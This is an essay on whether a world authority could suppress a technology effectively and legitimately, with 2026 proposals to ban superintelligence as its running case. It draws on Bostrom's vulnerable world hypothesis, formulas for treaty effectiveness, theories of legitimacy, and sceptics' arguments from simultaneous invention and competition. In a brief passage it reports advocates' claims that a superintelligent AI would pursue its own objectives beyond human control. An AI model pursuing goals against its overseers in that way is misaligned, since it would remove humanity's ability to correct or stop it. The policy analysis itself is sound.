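# Whether a central authority can suppress a technology worldwide, effectively and legitimately

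## What suppressing a technology means, and how to judge the authority that tries

Suppressing a technology means stopping people who want it from developing, making or using it. Governments have attempted this with weapons, drugs, industrial chemicals and crops, sometimes alone and sometimes by treaty. The most ambitious version would rely on a central authority, a single body whose decisions to permit or forbid a technology bind every actor worldwide. Whether such a body could work is a separate question from whether it would have the right to rule over societies that differ in values, wealth and power, though it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

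Both came up in September 2026 over artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people at intellectual work in general. On 21 September, more than 20 national leaders, led by Finland and Norway, issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the most advanced systems, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour later, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

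In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then unveiled a bill that goes much further than the leaders did. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress, and even if it did, it would bind American laboratories and leave most others free. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Aguirre (2026) proposes that every country halt the most dangerous capabilities under its own laws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit,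 is a draft treaty that would begin with the United States and China and add other nations later.

### What a ban forbids, and for how long

A ban can apply to research, production, possession or use, and which of these it covers determines what the authority must be able to detect. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade armies to use poison gas but left them free to make and store it. Use on a battlefield has witnesses, whereas research may need only a few people in a room, so forbidding research requires either very intrusive checking or the researchers' cooperation. Researchers sometimes cooperate without being told to by any world body. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes how climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented even small-scale research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet.

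The stages also affect one another. Korzekwa notes that up to about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear power capacity cut the cost of a kilowatt by a constant fraction. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, engineers had fewer chances to try small changes in design, and the technology stopped getting cheaper. So a limit on building can slow development, and slower development makes people less eager to build. Korzekwa is very unsure that this would hold for AI, where developers might get most of the way to a dangerous system while releasing little to the public.

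Proposals also differ in how long suppression would last. The Sanders bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, to delay it until 2040, because people cannot prevent it but can use the time to prepare, in the project's view. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), reserves the word "restraint" for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely and treats delay separately. Maas observes that most thinkers who give great weight to the distant future want advanced AI to arrive eventually. For them, renouncing it permanently makes sense mainly if the chance of making AI safe is tiny.

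A delay and a permanent ban need different tests. A ten-year delay may be a complete success for someone who needed that time to solve a safety problem, but a failure for someone who thinks the technology should never exist. A delay also needs somebody with the power to end it.

Suppression can also be partial, and its value then depends on how the harm grows as the technology spreads. Two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one, so halving the number of plants halves that problem. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restrictions as successful as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

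### Measuring a ban against the world without it

A ban's effectiveness is how much it reduces the amount of the technology that exists, and for how long. Measuring this requires an estimate of how much would have existed without the ban, because no one can observe that directly.

*Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000) sets out a way of doing so for pollution treaties. Let N be the amount of the harmful activity with no agreement, A the amount under the agreement, and O the amount in the best outcome that the states could reach together. The score is then

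(N − A) / (N − O)

and it runs from 0, for an agreement that changed nothing, to 1, for one that achieved all it could. Two treaties on air pollution that drifts across European borders turned out to have had a positive effect, but one well short of the optimum.

The score depends heavily on N, as an example with invented numbers shows. Nine states hold a certain weapon under a treaty, and the best outcome would be none. If twenty states would have built the weapon without the treaty, the score is 11/20, or 0.55. If only ten would ever have tried, it is 1/10, or 0.1. We can count the states that hold the weapon, but we can't observe how many would have built it without the treaty. If no state ever wanted the weapon, the score is 0/0, which is undefined. This is the right result, because the absence of a technology that nobody wanted is no evidence that bans work.

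AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a test to weed out such cases. Some actor must have had reason to expect substantial value from the technology, and must have passed it up because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. Few cases have been tested this way. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also has a longer list of merely plausible cases, from airships to genetically modified crops. Even the three investigated cases are open to doubt. Korzekwa puts the total value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but gives as the biggest reason for doubt that much of it would have gone to the public at large, and that it is hard to say what any one company or government gave up. Chemical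 and biological weapons raise a similar worry. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes them as unreliable, hard to control and often less useful in war than conventional arms, all of which made them easier to give up.

Maas thinks the opposite mistake, underestimating how often states have shown restraint, is also common. Weapons that were built are famous, while abandoned plans are little known, and later readers tend to assume that a state gave up a technology only because it would never have worked.

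Even when people forgo a technology they want, an authority may not be the reason. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, which Maas counts as a case of delay. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris as arms on which states have shown mutual restraint without any formal agreement. A fair test of a central authority therefore measures what it added to the habits, costs and fears already holding people back.

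### How much power the authority would need

The answer depends partly on the technology. Many technologies are dual use, meaning they serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Korzekwa remarks that a nuclear plant under construction is recognisable fairly early, but a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that the civilian chemical, biological and nuclear industries are at least partly separable from the weapons, while AI is valuable to both armies and businesses. Where permitted and forbidden work look the same, an authority must either inspect a great deal of innocent activity or forbid some of it. So the best outcome for a dual-use technology, the O in the formula, is usually well above zero.

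Suppressing a technology is easier when there is a chokepoint, a scarce input that anyone making the technology needs, such as enriched uranium. The MIRI draft concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and proposes controlling the hardware instead, because advanced AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks in design and manufacture.

Suppressing a technology is harder when there are holdouts, which are states, firms or groups that stay outside a ban or break it while others comply. Who holds out matters as much as how many do. A worldwide halt on advanced AI could probably last, at least for a while, without a country that has no chips and few researchers, but it could hardly last without the United States, which is why Trump's refusal matters.

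The bodies that might suppress a technology range from very weak to very strong. The weakest is a treaty secretariat, which arranges meetings and collects reports but forbids nothing. The states police one another, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that arms control in general relies mostly on reciprocity, with each state complying as long as the others do. An inspectorate backed by sanctions is stronger. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites and can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose penalties. A body that owns the key inputs, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, is stronger still, as is one that may use force against violators.

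Today's global institutions are well short of that end of the range. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, observe that, unlike governments, such institutions do not seek a monopoly on legitimate violence, and that their design and major actions require the consent of states. The MIRI draft is harder to place. An Executive Council, made up at first and perhaps permanently of the United States and China, would have the power to amend the agreement and verify compliance, and a technical body would keep the thresholds up to date. The central authority would be two governments acting together, with no independent world agency above them.

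### The right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. It has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. The public may distrust a fair and careful institution or support an unjust one.

Having the right to rule also means more than being correct. People under a legitimate institution have what Buchanan and Keohane call content-independent reasons to comply, which hold whether or not they like a particular rule. A club member, for example, has such a reason to follow the club's rules after agreeing to do so. These reasons matter a good deal for suppression. Anyone who already thinks a technology is too dangerous to build doesn't need an authority to say so, so the hard case is a laboratory or government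 that disagrees.

Such a right could come from consent and procedure (who agreed, who had a voice, and whether the process was open) or from results. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, uses the established terms "input" and "output" legitimacy for these two sources and finds that real institutions rest on different mixtures of them.

Consent is hard to establish at world level. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to confer by signing a treaty. They add that a weak democracy's signature may be barely voluntary if staying out would ruin the country. A vote of all humanity isn't possible either, because there is no global public and no institutions to serve one. Under their own standard, the continuing consent of democratic states is still a strong presumptive requirement, alongside moral,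 practical and procedural conditions.

An authority that suppresses a technology has a particular difficulty justifying its rule by its results. If it prevents a catastrophe, it can't show the harm it averted, while the people it stopped can point to what they lost. Its legitimacy would then depend on the same unobservable N as its claim to be effective. Its officials may also have an incentive to forbid too much because, as Korzekwa notes, regulators take the blame for approvals that go badly but get little credit for those that go well.

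Legitimacy also affects effectiveness. The other ways to get people to obey are force and inducements, which Bernstein points out are often scarce, costly or unavailable at the global level. A body that most governments regard as entitled to its powers can manage with fewer inspectors and threats.

### Four combinations, four positions

An authority may be effective, legitimate in the normative sense, both or neither.

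| | Has the right to rule | Lacks the right to rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective** | The Montreal Protocol, by which states agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals | The firearms ban of the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, who answered to no electorate |
| **Not effective** | The Biological Weapons Convention, which most states have joined and no inspectorate enforces | Drug prohibition, in the eyes of its critics: the trade persists, and poor growers bear much of the cost |

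These placements are open to argument. The ozone case is the firmest, and *Lessons for COP30* reports that 98% of the substances concerned have been phased out. The germ-weapons treaty may have done some good by making the weapons shameful, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites it as an example of how little security an agreement may provide without credible verification, meaning inspection or another check that parties are complying. Maas says the Japanese ban lasted 250 years, though that doesn't establish how complete it was. Defenders of drug control would move it one column to the left, since nearly every government has signed the drug treaties.

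People who debate worldwide suppression hold broadly four positions. Some believe a sufficiently dangerous technology calls for one authority with the power to block it, because a single holdout can undo everyone else's restraint. Sceptics answer that no authority can hold back a useful technology for long, since knowledge spreads, costs fall and someone always gains by breaking the ban. Others fear the authority might succeed, because any powerful state would want to control a body strong enough to stop a technology everywhere, and the body's own staff might extend its powers to new purposes. Still others think professional norms, national laws and bargains among the states that matter most can restrain a technology without a central authority.

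Much of their disagreement is factual. Can a ruler keep out a technology that neighbouring countries are using? Will rival states forgo a weapon that would give them an advantage? When can inspectors tell compliance from cheating, and who compensates the people who give something up? How much does enforcement cost, and who pays? The remaining question is partly moral. Could societies so unequal, and with such different values, all have good reason to obey the same body?

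## The case for one authority with power to block

People who want one authority with power to block a technology worry most that a single holdout, whether a government or a small group, could bring disaster on everyone else. This worry is about as old as the atomic bomb. The EA Forum wiki entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version to Bertrand Russell, who told the House of Lords in 1945 that making war rare was no longer enough and that the world had to abolish it. The Baruch Plan followed a year later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most developed version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

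### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball largely by luck rather than careful policy.

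In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. A thought experiment called "easy nukes" supposes that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret.

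If the US government then banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, physicists who lost their jobs would guess the reason, somebody would leak it, and scientists abroad would discover it for themselves. Confiscating glass and batteries wouldn't work much better, because shards would lie around for years and some people would hoard batteries. In the optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities, and that the survivors would live under constant surveillance, with execution on the spot for possessing the wrong materials. In the pessimistic scenario, society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

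### What makes a world vulnerable

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation gets far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

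The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody abhors, and there is no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have widely varying motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

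Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could then bring about disaster.

| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups bent on destruction | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whichever side attacks first can wipe out the other's nuclear arsenal | Powerful states, each afraid of being second | Global governance strong enough to bind those states |
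| 2b | "Worse global warming": a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Very many people, each doing slight damage for private gain | Global governance that makes every state regulate |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who wrongly think it safe | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

A Type 1 vulnerability doesn't require many bad people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

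### Why only policing and governance are left

Humanity could try to make a vulnerable world safe by restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing much better, or governing globally. Bostrom thinks the first two can solve only part of the problem.

Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing particular lines of research makes more sense. Bostrom, for example, would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers and speed up protective technologies such as disease monitoring. But if destruction stays easier than defence, this only delays disaster.

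Changing people's motives does surprisingly little to reduce Type 1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing destroyers it would take for a given technology to cause devastation. It could be one or many thousands. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall within any tenfold step of that range. Halving the residual moves it only 0.3 of a step, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. The risk then falls by 10% (0.3/3) if the range covers three steps, and by 5% (0.3/6) if it covers six.

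Narrower measures have gaps too. Restricting materials works for uranium but would not work for a material as common as glass, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. That leaves policing and global governance, and in some cases the world would need both. A state with perfect control of its own territory could still launch a first strike. A treaty among states can't stop a lone biologist unless each state polices its own laboratories, and if one state refused, a pandemic could start there and spread to all the others.

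The policing would be extreme. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the feeds for suspicious activity, and officers intervene before anyone can finish a weapon. Bostrom thinks this may soon be affordable.

Bostrom claims only that both capacities are necessary for a *general* ability to stabilise the world, whatever technologies are invented. Particular dangers may have less drastic remedies, and Bostrom suggests starting with some of them, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories. The authority's powers would cover only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and disputes that could end in devastation. It would not need to run trade policy or schools.

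The argument also doesn't settle who should hold the powers. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else, and that the solution might involve means that are not fully legitimate. So even if Bostrom is right, his case is only that such an authority would be effective, and its right to rule needs a separate argument.

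Bostrom also argues for building these institutions before any black ball appears, because agreeing on them afterward could take too long. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A biological discovery might leave days or hours to respond. But Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If both are right, governments may not agree to create an authority until it is too late for it to help.

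### The weakest link, in numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows why a few holdouts matter so much. If n states can each make a banned technology, and each has an independent chance p of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one defects is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 states independently has a 2% chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33% a year and 98% over ten years. Cutting each state's annual chance tenfold, to 0.2%, lowers the total to about 4% a year, but that still leaves about a 33% chance of a breach within a decade.

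A defector may have good intentions. Bostrom points out that when many actors judge the same risk, each with some error, the most optimistic may go ahead even if nearly all the others judge correctly. This "unilateralist's curse" gets worse as more actors become able to go ahead. An authority that took the decision away from individual states would remove the curse, but everyone would then depend on one body's judgement.

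But these figures depend heavily on the assumption that states defect independently. States often respond to the same events, such as a war or a cheap new method. In the extreme case, where all 20 defect together or none does, the annual chance of any defection is 2% instead of 33%, but the whole ban collapses when it happens.

States also respond to one another, so one defection may start a race and a firm coalition may prevent one. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, written to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if the major powers believed superintelligence would kill everyone, and made clear that they would treat any attempt to build it as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't risk it. The coalition would use military force as a last resort. On this view, a state's chance of defecting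 depends mainly on what its leaders and neighbours believe, so shared beliefs could lower all 20 chances at once without a world authority.

The states are also unlikely to be equally tempted to defect. Suppose 19 of them each have a 0.2% chance of defecting in a given year and one has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one defects is about 23% a year, and making the 19 perfectly reliable would only reduce it to 20%. A bargain with the one tempted state would be worth far more than a uniform system of inspection for everyone.

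The biggest gap is that the fall from 2% to 0.2% is an assumption. Only evidence about real bans can show whether an authority could achieve it.

### The argument from imposed risk

A different argument is that imposing a grave risk on everyone else without their consent is unjust, even when disaster is unlikely.

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had found a 1% chance of ending all life, and needed another ten years to be sure. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead, fearing that Hitler would get the bomb first. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a 1% chance of killing everyone would have meant 23 million expected deaths, mostly in countries that had no say in the test.

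National sovereignty is a weak defence for a country that fails to control a dangerous technology, because the risk crosses borders. Bostrom considers a country that refuses to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy, in a world where one person could start a pandemic that kills billions. The country might be admirable in other ways, but other states would have grounds for complaint.

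In September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk also warned the Human Rights Council that very few men control AI, with hardly any limits on their power, and urged countries to agree on red lines, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. A week later Türk wrote that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), former British defence secretary Des Browne describes joining more than 800 other prominent people in a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is widespread public consent and scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

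Even if nobody may impose this risk, it does not follow that one body may forbid it. The easiest defence of giving one body that power is that a common judge might be fairer than letting every endangered state decide for itself which foreign laboratories to shut down. If states decided for themselves, the strongest would do most of the shutting down, on their own judgement and in their own interest.

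Consent is an awkward basis for such an authority, however. A ban also harms people who may not have agreed to it, such as patients the technology might have cured. And if every activity that puts strangers at risk needed everyone's permission, nobody could fly a plane. The argument therefore has to be limited to *grave* risks, and somebody has to decide which risks are grave. It is most persuasive when a technology could kill vast numbers of people and those at risk stand to gain little from it.

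### The case as its supporters made it in 2026

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in *Persuasion* in June 2026, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a worldwide prohibition. Miotti argues that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, unlike a nuclear weapon, which remains a tool, and that no technical method of controlling such a system is in sight. Miotti adds that even if someone found a method, nothing would stop another company or country from building superintelligence without it.

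Miotti thinks a ban is enforceable because making advanced AI is a large industrial process. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines it needs, and NVIDIA in the United States designs most of the chips. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. But better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and perhaps even put superintelligence within reach of terrorists. In a second essay that September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

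This case for worldwide suppression would leave the power to block with governments. Each member state would ban superintelligence at home, and members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker than Miotti suggests. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but that only shows that states have not used weapons they already have. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Miotti believes, building it is already the disaster, so the closer comparison is that at least nine states have built nuclear weapons.

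Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (*TIME*, September 2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. These precedents show that rival states can share rules and institutions. They give less support for a body with a veto, since the World Health Organization can't order a government to do anything.

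Robinson's other public positions suggest a distinction between AI in general and superintelligence. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, Robinson said in a statement for The Elders, a group of former political leaders, that voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries were not enough and that AI needed binding, globally agreed rules. Robinson also signed a declaration, published by The Elders, accepting that AI "is here to stay". Yet *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Robinson among the first signatories of the call that Browne joined. These positions are compatible if most AI needs regulation and only superintelligence needs a ban.

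### Whether the case assumes the danger

An obvious objection is that this argument assumes the danger instead of proving it. Bostrom's definition seems especially vulnerable to this. His hypothesis is that civilisation faces devastation unless it leaves a condition he defines partly as weak policing and weak global governance, so anyone who accepts the hypothesis has more or less accepted stronger policing and governance as the remedy.

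That is a fair point about the definition, but the definition doesn't establish whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom calls this an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. The case for stronger governance is therefore conditional, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This answers the charge of circularity, but it requires someone to estimate that probability and compare it with the dangers of the authority itself. Bostrom explicitly leaves that comparison to others.

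There is little evidence about how likely the hypothesis is to be true. No invention has yet devastated civilisation by Bostrom's measure, which counts somewhat against it. This record would prove little if the threshold were extinction, because nobody would be left to record a failure, but a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. On the other side, experts sometimes make terrible mistakes. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. There are also people who would use such weapons. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological ones. None of this shows that a technology both destructive enough and easy enough is coming.

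The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor because technologies build on one another, so researchers could map the possible ones in advance and find the black balls without drawing them. A good map would make narrow bans more practical and reduce the need for a power to watch everybody. Ćirković adds that totalitarian control may radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual.

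Supporters of such an authority rely mainly on expert testimony when the technology is superintelligence. Browne contrasts the physicists of 1945, who calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere and found it negligible, with AI scientists, who say they know of no way to control a system smarter than themselves. This testimony is a good reason to want better evidence before anyone builds one, but it is not a calculation showing that the risk is high.

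Supporters' own premises imply conditions under which their case would fail. Bostrom holds that a particular vulnerability closes once protective technology makes it affordable to prevent the damage, and that the drawbacks of surveillance and global power could still outweigh his whole argument. Under the call that Browne and Robinson signed, the prohibition would end if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe to develop and the public consented. Miotti's plan would become impractical if superintelligence could be built without a visible industrial process.

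The hardest case for a ban is partial reassurance about the risk. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but argues that the real odds are far worse. If research improved the odds to about 95 to 5, most people would still find the risk intolerable, but states would be much more tempted to break the ban.

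## The case that no authority can hold a technology back for long

Sceptics expect that someone will eventually give in to the temptation to break a ban, however dangerous the technology is. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, make an especially bold version of this claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now, because physical constraints and economic incentives leave little choice. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

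Proponents concede that governments may manage to delay or regulate a technology that gives its users a large advantage, but they deny that humanity can do without it altogether. Several separate arguments support this view, some better than others.

### Simultaneous invention

Stopping one inventor achieves little if someone else is about to have the same idea. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that scientific discoveries were normally made by more than one person and that those made only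 once needed a special explanation.

Technologies are probably hard to hold back for long because inventions depend on earlier ones, so when the last prerequisite arrives, many people can take the next step. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described a similar pattern in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Researchers had some of the key ideas for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Dafoe thinks that if they hadn't, somebody would have come up with the ideas soon after computers became cheap enough, because any doctoral student could then have afforded the experiments.

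Multiple discoveries are good evidence that no single inventor or company is indispensable. They are much weaker evidence about whether an authority with worldwide reach could suppress a technology, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. Both needed electricity and the mineral cryolite, and a body that controlled either one could have stopped them both. An authority might be able to block many inventors at once by controlling something they all need. A list of multiple discoveries also can't include things that people could have invented but didn't.

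Any ban that comes very early is hard to define and enforce without also blocking useful work. In 2026 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared banning advanced AI to banning jet engines in 1920, about 17 years before there was a working one. A legislator in 1920 could hardly have described a jet engine, and an inspector wouldn't have known what to look for. Governments could have banned all turbine research, but they would have lost a lot of useful engineering.

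A ban on a technology that has not yet been invented is hard to write, but it becomes easier as the technology gets closer. By the early 1930s Frank Whittle had patented a design for a jet engine, so an inspector would have had a drawing to work from. Current proposals to halt advanced AI also name inputs that developers already use, such as specialised chips and large data centres. The comparison with the jet engine is a stronger objection to a ban on an unknown future method that needs none of these inputs.

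### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom, who also made the case for global policing, gave sceptics one of their most general arguments. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide.

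A capability is broader than a technology. The jet engine, for example, is only one way to cross an ocean in a day. A ban could eliminate jet engines forever without contradicting the conjecture, as long as people found another way to cross in that time. So anyone who fears a capability has to worry about every technology that could provide it.

Bostrom gives two reasons why a capability might be developed even if people neglect it. They might reach it indirectly while working on something else, or general progress in instruments and understanding might make it so easy to develop directly that a tiny effort is enough. In the second case, a ban can fail even if enforcement never weakens, because the forbidden project keeps getting easier to hide.

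Some arithmetic shows how long this might take. Suppose a forbidden project costs C today, inspectors can find any project that costs more than D, and the cost halves every h years. Inspectors will then lose the ability to find it after

h × log₂(C / D) years.

If a project costs $1 billion, its cost halves every two years, and inspectors can find anything above $1 million, the project will become too small to detect in about 20 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slowly the delay grows as inspections improve. Making inspections ten times as sensitive, so that they can find a $100,000 project, adds less than seven years.

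Slowing the fall in cost helps more. If the cost halved every four years instead of every two, the 20 years would become 40. A ban may itself slow the fall somewhat, as restrictions on building did with nuclear power. But work in neighbouring fields that nobody has forbidden also lowers costs. To suppress a technology for a very long time, an authority might have to restrict more and more of that work, which would bring it closer to the general end of research that Bostrom's condition describes.

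The conjecture can't by itself show that a permanent ban would fail. Bostrom points out that it would be false if some capability stayed too difficult forever, or if people could develop a necessary technology but never did, even though other research continued. A successful permanent ban could be an example of the second case, so using the conjecture to prove that such a ban is impossible would assume the conclusion. The conjecture also has no deadline, so a ban could last 500 years without contradicting it. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

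Bostrom's essay argues more directly against permanence. For humanity to halt technological development at some level, enough people would first have to become unwilling to continue. The halt would then have to leave no country or underground movement able to carry on, and last for tens of thousands of years, without mind control or worldwide surveillance so intensive that they themselves transformed the human condition. Bostrom is discussing a halt to development in general, but much of his argument also applies to a permanent ban on one technology. A delay until 2040, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes for superintelligence, needs to last only 14 years.

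### When competition decides

Competition gives people a reason to adopt a technology even if they would all prefer a world without it. Some historians say that technology merely opens a door and leaves people free not to go through it. Dafoe replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group. Leaders can see this danger coming, so it can push them to adopt the technology before they lose a war.

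Dafoe's main example is Tokugawa Japan, which did without firearms for about two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853. The historian Thomas Hughes gives a less dramatic example. Britain long kept small, local electricity systems, which arguably suited its decentralised politics, but moved to a national grid when the extra cost became too great in wartime.

How quickly competition works depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the one that refuses a technology grows by 2% a year. If the adopter grows by 3% a year, it takes about 71 years to become twice as large as the other. If it grows by 10%, it takes about nine. A country could refuse a technology that raised growth to 3% for a generation without falling very far behind, but refusing one that raised it to 10% would quickly become dangerous. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI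 to be more like the second.

Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states speeds up the adoption of new technology, because leaders who fear attack or coercion from abroad are more willing to enact policies that encourage it. If they are right, a world with less rivalry should adopt technologies more slowly, even without a ban.

Dafoe has argued since a 2015 academic paper that whether people seem to control technology depends partly on the scale of the study. A historian who studies a single decision sees people with different ideas choosing among several designs, while someone who studies centuries sees trends that nobody chose. Dafoe compares this to water, where the wind explains the ripples and the moon explains the tides. A society may be free to refuse a technology for decades but unable to refuse it permanently.

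On this account, competition is decisive only if the technology gives a real advantage, some group has adopted it, and that group can put pressure on those who refuse it. The sea protected Japan from such pressure for a long time. Dafoe also thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although fear of falling behind an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics.

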